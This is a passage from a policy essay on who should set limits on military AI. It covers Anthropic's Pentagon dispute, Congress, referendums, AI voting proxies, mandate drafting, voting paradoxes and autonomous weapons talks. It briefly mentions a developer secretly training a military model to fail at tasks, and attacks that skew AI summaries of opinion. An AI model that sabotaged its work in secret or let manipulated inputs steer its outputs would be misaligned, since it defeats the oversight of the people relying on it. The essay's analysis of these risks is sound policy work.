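That argument supports Anthropic's refusal on weapons much better than its refusal on surveillance. Whether a lawful surveillance programme endangers democracy is a political question, and people who build models have no special authority to answer it. By David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, even if Amodei was right, that did not make him the boss. The company also chose on its own to accept offensive cyber operations and reject autonomous weapons, and people who might have drawn the line elsewhere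 had no say.

The third claim is that Congress should set the limits. The Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces, and a statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers and outlast any one secretary. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks Congress to put such limits into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy.

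However, Congress may not act. The Arms Control Association reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a version of the FY2027 NDAA with rules on AI and autonomous weapons. It would also create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. On 14 July, an attempt to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46 because it needed 60 in favor, and the Senate did not return to the bill. Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212, and it would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. Relations with the Pentagon were already strained after what Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes as a year of public disagreements.

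In late November, committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. A rule can be dropped at this stage even if both chambers want it. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that the House committee's chairman doubts major reforms to let the military repair its own equipment will survive, although both versions contain right-to-repair provisions. The rules on AI could be dropped in the same way, and few voters would know who had removed them.

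If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Democratic majority starts again. If it finishes before then, some of the members who vote on the final text will have just lost their seats. They can still legally vote, but they no longer have to worry about the next election. Congress might also permit both of the uses that Anthropic refused, and anyone who wants Congress to decide because the decision should be democratic has to accept that possibility.

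### Whether refusals protect democracy

A more general argument also supports Anthropic's refusal. A government that wants to abuse its power needs many people to help, and any of them may decline. Elaine Scarry made this point about soldiers, who ratify a war by fighting it. Officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and engineers can resign. AI could make many of these people unnecessary. A state that once needed thousands of analysts to watch its citizens might need only a few officials and a model, which would leave the model's developer as one of the last outsiders able to refuse.

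In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Seventeen former national security officials later asked the appeals court to rehear the case. They warned that no company can keep a promise to build safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity.

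Critics reply that a private veto is itself unaccountable power. An officer who disobeys an order may have to defend that choice before a court-martial, which can consider whether the order was lawful, but a company that refuses a lawful use answers mainly to its owners and customers. If State A's supplier refused to let its software launch interceptors without approval, and a salvo then got through, the families of those killed could not vote out the supplier's board.

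The strength of such a veto depends on how many suppliers could do the job. Suppose each capable supplier independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing a certain use. With one supplier, the government is refused half the time, but with five, all of them refuse only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). When there are many suppliers, one company's refusal takes little power away from an elected government, but it also does little to stop an abuse. A sole supplier could stop an abuse, but it could just as easily stop a policy that most voters support.

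Suppliers are not really independent either, because each can see what happened to the first one that refused. If punishing that company cut the others' chances of refusing to 20 percent each, all five would refuse about once in 3,000 cases. This is the best reason to worry about the designation, even for someone who thinks Anthropic's position was wrong.

In 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives, since OpenAI signed within hours and Hegseth said there were many other vendors. But it could not replace Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. So Anthropic had some power to delay the Pentagon but probably not to stop it.

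A delay can be useful if it gives a legislature time to decide. Anthropic refused publicly and offered to make way for a competitor, which left the final decision with elected institutions. A developer that secretly trained a military model to fail at certain tasks would be making that decision itself, however good its motives. The Pentagon said it feared this, and the fear is reasonable with any supplier whose models nobody can fully inspect. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had done it or planned to.

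It is harder to say what should happen if Congress explicitly authorises a use and the only capable supplier still refuses. Compelling the company under the Defense Production Act would give elected officials control, but it would remove the protection refusals are supposed to provide. The state could instead build its own system, which would avoid forcing anyone to take part but might take years.

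### If the parties changed places

The dispute shows that in 2026 the United States had not settled who sets the limits on military AI. No statute addressed the question directly, so the parties argued about it through contract terms and procurement law. One dispute cannot show how often companies refuse for good reasons or how often governments punish them unfairly. This one took place during a war, between an unusually outspoken company and an administration that had its own quarrels with the company.

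In this dispute, people can also easily confuse their view of who should decide with their view of Anthropic or Trump. Suppose a later president wants a human to approve every strike, but the dominant supplier refuses to sell a model that waits for approval because its chief executive believes the delay kills soldiers. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would probably object to this one, and some who criticized Anthropic might defend the supplier's freedom of contract. Anyone who proposes a general rule should be willing to apply it to both Anthropic and this supplier.

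Other countries would face a different version of the problem. In a parliamentary system, legislators can remove a government between elections, which shortens the chain of delegation. But most states have no leading AI developer of their own. If State A buys its air-defence software from a foreign company, that company might refuse to supply an update during a crisis, or its home government might order it to refuse. State A's voters could not remove the company or the foreign government, and its parliament could not compel either of them by law.

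## Which weapons decisions a public vote could reach in time

Even if everyone agreed that State A's voters should set the limits on its air-defence system, whatever its supplier or generals wanted, the voters could decide only questions that can wait for a vote. They would also need to learn enough to judge each question without State C learning the same things, and enough free time to consider them all.

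### Years, weeks, minutes and seconds

Buying a weapon takes long enough for several votes. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that major American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon intended its faster route to take five years. Even a Swiss initiative that took 46 months to reach the ballot would fit within either period.

A military campaign leaves only days or weeks to make a decision. If the United States had called a referendum on the day it attacked Iran at the end of February 2026 and allowed 11 weeks for debate, as the Swiss did in 1963, Americans would have voted in mid-May, well after support for the war had begun to fall.

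According to Dumbacher in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a missile from Russia would take roughly 30 minutes to reach the continental United States. Detecting the attack and carrying out a launch order would use up much of that time. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

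Air defence can be faster still. If A's radar first detects a missile 60 kilometres away and the missile flies at one kilometre a second, it arrives a minute later. The interceptor needs part of that minute to reach the missile, so an officer might have 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

Time is only one of the constraints. The table sets out all four for State A, and its numbers of decisions are rough guesses.

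| Level of decision | Time available | Number of decisions | What C could learn from an open vote | What voters would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 5 to 12 years | One every few years | That A wants the system, which its budget may show anyway | Cost, purpose, record of accidents |
| General rules | Months, outside a crisis | A few a year | What the software will not shoot at | What each wording would let the software do |
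| Deployment | Days or weeks | Dozens a year | Where the batteries are | Intelligence about C's plans |
| Single use of force | Seconds or minutes | Hundreds a day in a war | Little, because C sees the launch | What the radar shows |

The need for secrecy makes it harder for the public to vote on general rules. To protect airliners, A's voters might forbid the system to fire at slow aircraft that transmit a civilian signal. C could read the rule and fit its drones with civilian transmitters. A could instead publish only the rule's aim, such as a maximum rate of errors, and keep the technical thresholds secret. Its voters would then know the aim but not whether the thresholds would achieve it.

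### What a vote costs in attention

If each of A's 10 million voters spends ten minutes on a question, the vote takes about 1.7 million hours of their time in total. Ten minutes is enough to read a leaflet and perhaps argue about it briefly.

| Number of votes | Time per voter | Time for the whole electorate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 minutes | 1.7 million hours |
| Ten a year | 1 hour 40 minutes a year | 17 million hours a year |
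| Ten a day | 1 hour 40 minutes a day, or 608 hours a year | 6.1 billion hours a year |

Ten votes a year would take each person about as long as watching a film. Ten a day would take 15 forty-hour weeks a year, which across the electorate equals about 3 million full-time jobs. Most people would stop voting long before the number reached ten a day, and the few who carried on would probably be those with the most free time or the strongest opinions.

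Even ten votes a day would cover only a small fraction of the decisions in a modern war. Mother Jones' figure for the targets Israel detected with AI works out to about 240 a day, even if the total was only 200,000. A voter who spent ten minutes on each would need 40 hours a day.

### Voting by phone during a war

Printing ballots and staffing polling stations takes weeks, so a vote within days would probably have to take place online. In Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), 21 computer scientists argue that no known technology can make online voting safe. Malware on a phone can send a different vote from the one its owner chose, and hackers or insiders can change votes on the server. People also cheat with paper ballots, but large frauds are usually caught. Online, one attacker anywhere in the world could change a very large number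 of votes without anyone noticing.

If 6 million of A's voters favoured a measure and 4 million opposed it, C could reverse the result by switching just over a million votes. Some systems let voters check how the server recorded their votes, but few people do. If 2 percent of voters checked, about 20,000 would find that their votes had been changed, but they could not prove it to election officials, who could hardly cancel a referendum over unproven complaints. C could also leave the votes alone and organise 20,000 false complaints to discredit an honest result.

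Estonia already votes online and has often faced Russian cyberattacks. One of the 21 signatories, replying to a reader, says the country has a lot of experience resisting them, but adds that its system depends on national smart identity cards and honest authorities, that voters' own devices remain vulnerable, and that past success guarantees nothing. If a country votes on a weapon, the state it would be aimed at is also the one most likely to attack the vote. Paper ballots would be safer, but they rule out any vote that cannot wait a few weeks.

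### Deciding earlier, or asking fewer people

Voters can avoid the time limit by approving a general rule before anyone fires a missile. One vote then covers any number of launches. But nobody can foresee every case, and C would look for the gaps. If the rule let the system fire without approval only at uncrewed missiles, C could send a few crewed aircraft among them. An officer would then have to decide within seconds whether the rule still applied.

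For deployments, A could keep a citizens' assembly on call, give its members security clearance, and summon them when the government wanted to move the system. If 201 members each spent 40 hours on a question, they would use about half a percent of the total time voters would spend on a referendum, but each member would consider the question for 240 times as long as an ordinary voter. Members could also read intelligence that A could not show to the whole electorate.

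But an assembly large enough to represent the public is bad at keeping secrets. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing something, the chance of a leak is 87 percent with 201 members and 12 percent with 13. But a group of 13 often misrepresents the country. If 60 percent of the public supports a deployment, a random group of that size will have a majority against it 23 percent of the time, compared with about 0.2 percent for a group of 201. The ministry would also decide who got clearance, and might turn away people with relatives in C or a history of protest. Everyone else would have to accept the assembly's decision without hearing its reasons.

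Elected delegates could respond within hours and build up knowledge over several years. A country might elect 15 people solely to rule on deployments, so that voters would not choose them for their views on unrelated issues such as taxes. However, the delegates would rely on the defence ministry for most of their information, and voters could not judge secret decisions at the next election. For example, voters might learn that an interceptor had hit an airliner, but not that the delegates had ignored a warning about it.

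A right to revoke would let the government deploy the system without asking voters, but they could cancel the deployment if enough of them signed a petition. This takes up people's time only when many of them object. It suits a battery that will stand on the border for years, but it is slow. When Swiss campaigners challenged the law that relaxed arms export rules, the vote came 11 months after parliament had passed the law. Voters also cannot revoke a deployment they have never heard of or a missile already launched. In wartime, C would have good reason to flood A with propaganda in favour of revoking.

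### Software that votes for people

AI proxies would avoid most of these delays. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes software that learns a person's political preferences, votes for her continuously and consults her when it is unsure. Ballots could then have hundreds of items. Such software might even make it possible to vote on a single launch, since it could predict 10 million people's answers without asking them.

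The best evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes a study of 267 Brazilians who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on half of the participants predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The most accurate model was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree. The models are several years old, and newer ones may do better.

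The difference in proxies' accuracy between supporters and opponents matters more than their average accuracy. Suppose 6 million of A's voters support a measure, 4 million oppose it, and the proxies are right 77 percent of the time. If they are equally accurate for both sides, they cast 5.54 million votes in favour and the measure passes. If they are instead right for about 70 percent of supporters and 87 percent of opponents, their average accuracy is still 77 percent, but they cast only 4.72 million votes in favour and the measure fails.

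Giving an AI proxy more information about a voter may do little to improve its predictions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with that person's new answers in 19 studies. An identical answer scored 1, and an answer one point away on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The model averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 when it was given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and the model's was only 0.20. On this evidence, a proxy mostly predicts how people like the voter would answer.

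Proxies could also argue with one another before they vote. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 Americans, who had to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an AI agent interviewed them and spoke for them, 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, and 6.1 when a single AI took their views and decided alone. Even when participants joined the discussion themselves, the other speakers were AI agents.

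In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. Agents built on one company's model also had more influence than agents built on four others. This is a problem for democratic control, which requires people to count as equals. If two of A's voters each had one proxy, the voter who had bought better software or written better instructions might have more power.

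Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that agents could discuss private information that governments cannot easily share. That would help with deployments, but they did not test it. A voter also could not check whether her agent had represented her well if it relied on facts she was not allowed to see. C could also try to manipulate the agents. Gudiño-Rosero shows that an attacker can write text that alters how an AI system summarises a group's opinions, so a weakness in one popular model might affect millions of votes at once.

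### Whether a predicted vote is consent

Better software might overcome many of these problems, but a prediction of what someone would probably choose is not consent, which she has to give herself. A surgeon who was 99 percent sure that a patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask, unless the patient was unconscious and needed the operation immediately. This exception does not excuse A's government, which cannot consult 10 million people in 20 seconds but could have asked them the month before.

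A voter who deliberately appoints a proxy consents to the arrangement, though not to each vote, much like a person who signs a power of attorney. How much that consent counts depends on whether she knew roughly how the proxy would vote, can see what it did and can dismiss it. In a decision to launch a weapon, she could not intervene between the proxy's prediction and the launch. Her only real decision would be the earlier appointment, so the proxy would be a kind of advance rule, but much harder to read than a written one.

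Swissinfo describes a proposal that addresses consent by giving citizens the binding vote. AI "digital twins" would vote first, and the authorities would publish the result. After a public debate, citizens would vote themselves, changing their twins' choices if they wished. That could improve an ordinary referendum, but it loses the speed that made proxies attractive for weapons decisions. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which examines AI votes cast for people who abstain, also concludes that participation is irreplaceable.

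Taking part in a discussion may also change people's minds. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but the discussions were short and the subject was a budget. Someone deciding whether strangers might die could learn much more from the discussion.

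### One person and ten minutes

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask military advisers for their views, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they must then transmit and carry out the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this power largely to policy tradition, which the government first codified in 1948. The rule began as a form of civilian control, because President Truman wanted to limit what his generals could do. Voters choose the president, but they don't set terms for when he may use the weapons. Scarry considers such an arrangement incompatible with consent.

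The short warning time justifies less of the president's power to launch alone than people often assume. A president under attack may have to decide within minutes whether to launch before the missiles land, but Dumbacher points out that he can also absorb the strike and retaliate with the surviving forces. In a first strike, the United States would choose the moment, so the president could consult other people.

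Since 2017, members of Congress have proposed a bill that would forbid spending money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota quotes the bill in full in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*. A strike would count as a first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed to the president that a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies had taken place. It is unclear whether missiles still in flight would count as an attack.

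Dumbacher reports that 61 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, but few members of Congress have signed on to bills to limit it. One objection to these bills is that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its own against an enemy that does them extreme damage. Another is that a debate in Congress could warn the target. A different proposal would let the president order retaliation immediately but delay the strike until a set hour, which would leave time to discover a false alarm. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this proposal because it could weaken deterrence.

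Governments have made firmer commitments about AI. American policy prevents the military from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a commitment Dumbacher worked on in government. In September 2026, two of the lawmakers behind the first-strike bill urged President Trump to get Xi to commit to keeping humans in control of launch decisions, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

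Human control of this kind can rest with a single person, who may have little opportunity to exercise judgment. Dumbacher considers false information the main danger AI poses to nuclear systems, and a president with less than ten minutes could hardly check a warning that software had produced or summarised.

### Where a direct vote can work

A's electorate could directly decide whether to develop the system, as long as the government admits the programme exists. It could also vote directly on general rules, if it did so in peacetime, on paper and only a few times a year. Voters would have more trouble understanding the wording of these rules than finding the time to vote on them.

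Whether a public vote could decide a deployment in time depends on how far ahead the government plans it. Voters could approve a permanent battery on the border with C, but for deployments during a war, they would need to decide before the war began where the system may go and for how long. Delegates or a security-cleared assembly could then apply those limits to places that A has to keep secret.

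Voters can control a single launch only through rules they set beforehand. Unlike most launches, a nuclear first strike leaves enough time for Congress to decide on it, but a referendum would give the target weeks of warning. When an interceptor must fire within 20 seconds, even the officer on duty may be too slow, so the voters' rule has to work without anyone interpreting it.

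## How a public mandate for an AI system could be written

State A's voters would have to write their rule precisely enough for engineers to build it into software, but plainly enough for 10 million people to understand what they were approving. Such a mandate needs at least nine terms.

| Term | What it settles | Draft for State A |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What voters are deciding | May the air force let the air-defence system launch interceptors without a person approving each launch? |
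| Electorate | Who may vote | All registered voters in A |
| Permitted and forbidden acts | What the system may do | It may fire at uncrewed missiles over A's territory. It may not fire at crewed aircraft or over State B. |
| Conditions | When it may do so | Only while A is under missile attack, and only if an officer can switch the system off |
| Winning threshold | How much support is enough | More than half of the votes cast |
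| Duration | When the authorisation ends | Two years after the vote |
| Interpreter | Who settles disputes over meaning | A panel of three judges, which publishes its reasons |
| Unforeseen cases | What happens where the text gives no answer | The system may not fire without approval |
| Revocation | How voters can withdraw it early | A vote in parliament, or a referendum if 100,000 voters sign a petition |

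The electorate is the entry most open to dispute, since B's people have a claim to take part, but even the plainer terms can be disputed. Suppose State C sends 40 propeller-driven drones with warheads towards A's capital. A colonel and a judge on the panel, both reading the text honestly, disagree about whether these are "uncrewed missiles". The colonel includes them because nobody is aboard and they explode on arrival. The judge excludes them because voters know the difference between a missile and a drone, and because a slow drone looks more like a light aircraft on radar.

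They could also disagree about whether an interception is "over A's territory" if the interceptor hits a missile one kilometre inside the border and drops the debris on a village in B. A might count as "under missile attack" from the moment C launches, when A's radar detects the launch or when A's government announces it. They could also disagree about whether an officer who has a switch but only 20 seconds to use it "can" switch the system off.

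A longer text could settle these points, but voters would have more to read and C would have more definitions to search for gaps. If the drafters stated only a purpose, such as protecting cities without endangering civilian aircraft, they would leave much of the decision to the interpreter. During an attack, the interpreter has no time to act, so the settings that make the software classify a radar track as a missile determine what "missile" means. The panel should therefore approve those settings beforehand and after every update.

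*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends several safeguards that would suit such a panel. Where nobody can explain every decision, the authorities should publish stable principles for the whole system and a log of changes. Reviews should have published deadlines, and remedies should correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. A panel that found the colonel's reading wrong could then change the software's settings before the next attack.

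### When majorities contradict each other

Good drafting cannot help if the voters' opinions, taken together, are inconsistent. Suppose A's electorate consists of three equal blocs, and everyone agrees that the system should fire without approval only if C's missiles are a grave threat and the system is reliable.

| | Is the threat grave? | Is the system reliable? | Should it fire without approval? |
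|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of voters accept each condition, yet two thirds reject autonomous fire, and no voter has reasoned incorrectly. Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the same problem when several judges decide a case together.

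A's government could hold separate votes on the threat and on reliability, win both, and announce that the public had accepted the case for autonomous fire. Its opponents could then hold and win a vote on autonomous fire itself. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that such contradictions will arise for some combinations of opinions under any method that counts everyone equally and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only people's views on that proposition.

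With a weapon, the vote on firing should prevail, because people can accept each reason for an act without consenting to the act. But the government would then struggle to learn from its defeat. It could win a two-thirds majority by convincing bloc 2 that the system is reliable or bloc 3 that the threat is grave, yet separate votes on those two claims would suggest that the public already believed both.

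The problem grows with the number of conditions. If a mandate has five conditions, and each of five equal blocs finds a different one unacceptable, every condition wins 80 percent in a separate vote but nobody supports the whole text. Voters who have approved each condition separately therefore still need a final vote on the whole mandate. Government experts discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) at the United Nations applied a similar rule to their December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in which no formulation counted as agreed until all of them were.

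### How the order of votes can decide the winner

A yes-or-no vote also hides the choice of what to put on the ballot. Suppose A can require a person to approve every launch, let the system fire by itself at missiles only, or let it fire by itself at any attacker, including crewed bombers. Three equal blocs of voters rank these options differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
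|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Any attacker | Missiles only | Human approval |
| Moderates | Missiles only | Human approval | Any attacker |
| Sceptics | Human approval | Any attacker | Missiles only |

The sceptics rank the compromise last because they expect C to evade it by sending crewed aircraft among its missiles. A would then risk machine errors for little protection.

Hawks and moderates prefer "missiles only" to human approval. Moderates and sceptics prefer human approval to "any attacker", but hawks and sceptics prefer "any attacker" to "missiles only". Each option therefore loses to another by two to one. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem.

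Whoever sets the order of votes can now pick the winner. If A first votes between human approval and "any attacker", human approval wins but then loses to "missiles only". If the first vote is between the two kinds of autonomous fire, "any attacker" wins but then loses to human approval. If the first vote is between human approval and "missiles only", "missiles only" wins but then loses to "any attacker". The option left out of the first vote always wins, as long as people vote for what they prefer. Voters who foresee the result can vote tactically, but then the totals no longer show what they want.

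Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if all voters arrange the options on one scale, from less autonomy to more, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. The sceptics break this pattern by ranking the middle option last. Proposals for a real mandate would also differ in targets, territory and duration, so voters would be less likely to share a single scale. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when proposals differ in several ways, someone who controls the agenda can usually reach almost any outcome through a series of majority votes, even if everyone votes for the option they prefer each time.

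The political scientist William Riker concluded from results like these that elections do not reveal a popular will, and that voting is useful mainly for removing officials. Gerry Mackie later re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that hardly any were real cycles. If Mackie is right, A will probably not face a cycle, but it cannot know this before the vote. Its ballot could ask voters to rank all three options, and the mandate could specify beforehand what happens if there is a cycle. Keeping human approval is an obvious fallback, although this gives that option an advantage.

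### What "strong public buy-in" would have to mean

The best-known demand for public consent to an AI system, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, leaves most of the nine terms open. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

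The statement's introduction, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, comes closest to defining superintelligence. It refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". But a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether its next model will do that, so a law would need a limit that someone could measure before training began.

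The second condition, "strong public buy-in", is even vaguer. "The public" could mean Americans or everyone in the world. Showing "buy-in" might take a referendum or only an opinion poll, and if a poll were enough, developers could try to create buy-in with an advertising campaign. One signatory could accept 55 percent support as "strong" and another could require 75 percent. The statement also does not specify who would certify the result, whether consent would cover one project or all of them, or whether the public could withdraw it after a company had started building.

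The statement's organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short, vague sentence is easier for people of different views to sign. The statement also leaves scientists to judge whether superintelligence is safe and the public to decide whether it is willing to accept it, which is worth copying because voters then do not have to agree on both at once. Separating the questions would avoid the discursive dilemma only if people trusted the scientists' answer. Bloc 2 in A would still vote no if it thought the experts were wrong about reliability.

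### Thresholds and expiry dates

A simple majority has a strong claim to be the fairest threshold. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

A supermajority rule does not treat the options equally, because it favors the status quo. Suppose 60 percent of A's voters support autonomous fire and any change needs two thirds. If a person currently approves each launch, the measure fails. But if the air force has already switched the system to autonomous fire, opponents would need two thirds to stop it and would fail even with 60 percent. Generals who wanted autonomous fire would therefore have a reason to introduce it before anyone voted. A mandate that requires a supermajority should state that human approval counts as the status quo, whatever the air force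 is doing when the vote is held.

Requiring a supermajority to allow autonomous fire makes sense only if wrongly allowing it would be worse than wrongly forbidding it, which is part of what voters disagree about. Supporters of a high threshold can argue that nobody can undo a wrongful launch, whereas voters who reject autonomous fire can still approve it next year. But forbidding it could also cause irreversible harm if a missile hits a city that autonomous fire would have protected.

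A double majority, like the Swiss requirement that both voters and cantons approve, could protect A's provinces near the border, where most of the debris would fall. But it would let a small minority block the measure. If A had ten provinces with a million voters each and six had to approve, opponents could block it with half the vote in five provinces, which is 2.5 million people, or a quarter of the electorate.

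Minimum turnout rules can let opponents defeat a measure by staying at home, even if they would lose by voting. Suppose at least half of an electorate of 10 million must vote, and 4.5 million people favour the measure while a million oppose it. If the opponents vote, turnout is 55 percent and the measure passes, but if they stay at home, turnout is 45 percent and it fails.

An expiry date favours the arrangement that existed before the mandate, because the mandate's supporters have to win every renewal. If each renewal had an independent 80 percent chance of success, only about a third of mandates would survive five renewals. In practice this advantage may reverse. After two years of autonomous fire, A might no longer employ enough trained officers to approve launches by hand, and voters would then feel they had to renew. To prevent this, the mandate could require the air force to keep training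 such officers. It should also provide for a war still under way when the two years end, perhaps by letting parliament extend the authorisation once, for 60 days, because otherwise C would know when to attack.

### Limits that no vote can lift

Some acts must stay forbidden whatever the threshold. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants. It prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians.

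A referendum can change A's own law, but a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking its obligations to others. A's voters could vote to leave a treaty, but the basic rules would still bind A as customary law, which applies even to states that have not signed a treaty. An officer who deliberately shot down an airliner could still face prosecution for a war crime, even if 90 percent of voters had approved.

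Under these rules, A's voters could later remove some of the draft's prohibitions but not others. They could lift the ban on autonomous fire at crewed aircraft for enemy bombers, which are lawful targets, but not for airliners. The law also leaves a good deal to judgment because it sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". A mandate could add a number, such as a maximum error rate, provided that it only made the rules stricter.

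States have not agreed on how these general rules apply to autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, and each binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. Members last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

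In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons. Its limits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), are much like those in A's draft. States should restrict the types of target, the duration and the area, keep the weapons under responsible human command, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had weakened the text in the final hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States had wanted more flexibility on human judgment.

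The decision on what to do next with this text depended heavily on the voting rule. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. But the committee could not compel the convention's members to negotiate, and those members decide by consensus.

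Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could adopt and update such a document without waiting for ratification, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. By the end of the conference, on the night of 20 November, the members had told the experts to produce an "instrument", recommend whether it should be binding, and report in 2028.

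This compromise is also a mandate whose wording was disputed. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with a word that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives as "elaborate". The text fits both the statement by the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding agreement was still possible, and Stop Killer Robots' description of the result as a "watered-down mandate".

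Critics blame the consensus rule, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" it against progress. The rule's defenders can reply that a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, still wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Its president told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). Until states agree on a treaty, A's voters would have to write any such ban into their own mandate.

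### Orders outside the mandate

Suppose C sends crewed bombers behind its missiles, and A's commander orders the software to fire at the bombers without approval. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on bombers, but the draft mandate does not let the software attack them without approval. If parliament had turned the mandate into a statute, the order would normally be illegal. But if the vote was only advisory, or if an emergency law lets commanders suspend the mandate, the order is lawful even though the voters did not authorise it.

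Engineers could build the software to refuse orders that exceed the voters' limit. The commander could still fire at the bombers, but an officer would have to approve each launch, as before the vote. This would enforce the limit even against the voters' own generals. But people could die if the limit were badly drafted or the software misapplied it. Any requirement to refuse should come from Parliament, not the supplier.

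The software could instead refer the order to someone with authority to settle the question. This should be the panel of judges, because the commander would confirm the order. Judges on call could answer within an hour, which is soon enough when a commander wants to change the rules for the coming night but too late when the bombers are a minute away. The mandate would therefore still need a default for urgent cases.

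A third possibility is for the software to predict what the voters would have wanted and act on it. Predicting that voters would consent does not mean they have consented, and there may be no clear public will to predict. If A's voters are divided like the blocs in the discursive dilemma, a forecast of their views on the threat and on reliability would favour firing, but a forecast of their views on firing itself would not. A commander could also get around any limit by claiming that the voters would have waived it.

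When there is no time to refer an order, refusing is the better default for acts that the voters deliberately excluded, even though holding fire can look indefensible. Suppose the software gives a 98 percent chance that a track is a bomber that would kill 30 people on the ground, and a 2 percent chance that it is an airliner with 150 people aboard. Firing would kill 3 passengers on average, while holding fire would lead to about 29 deaths on the ground, so a system built to minimise expected deaths would fire. But these probabilities come from the same software whose reliability many voters doubted. If the true chance of an airliner were 20 percent, firing would kill 30 passengers on average, while holding fire would lead to 24 deaths on the ground.

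Refusal makes less sense in cases the voters never considered. Suppose radar shows that an interceptor already in flight is heading for an airliner. The draft forbids firing without approval, but no clause authorises the system to divert or destroy an interceptor after launch. The system should do so anyway. A better default for unforeseen cases would be to take the available action that does the least irreversible harm.

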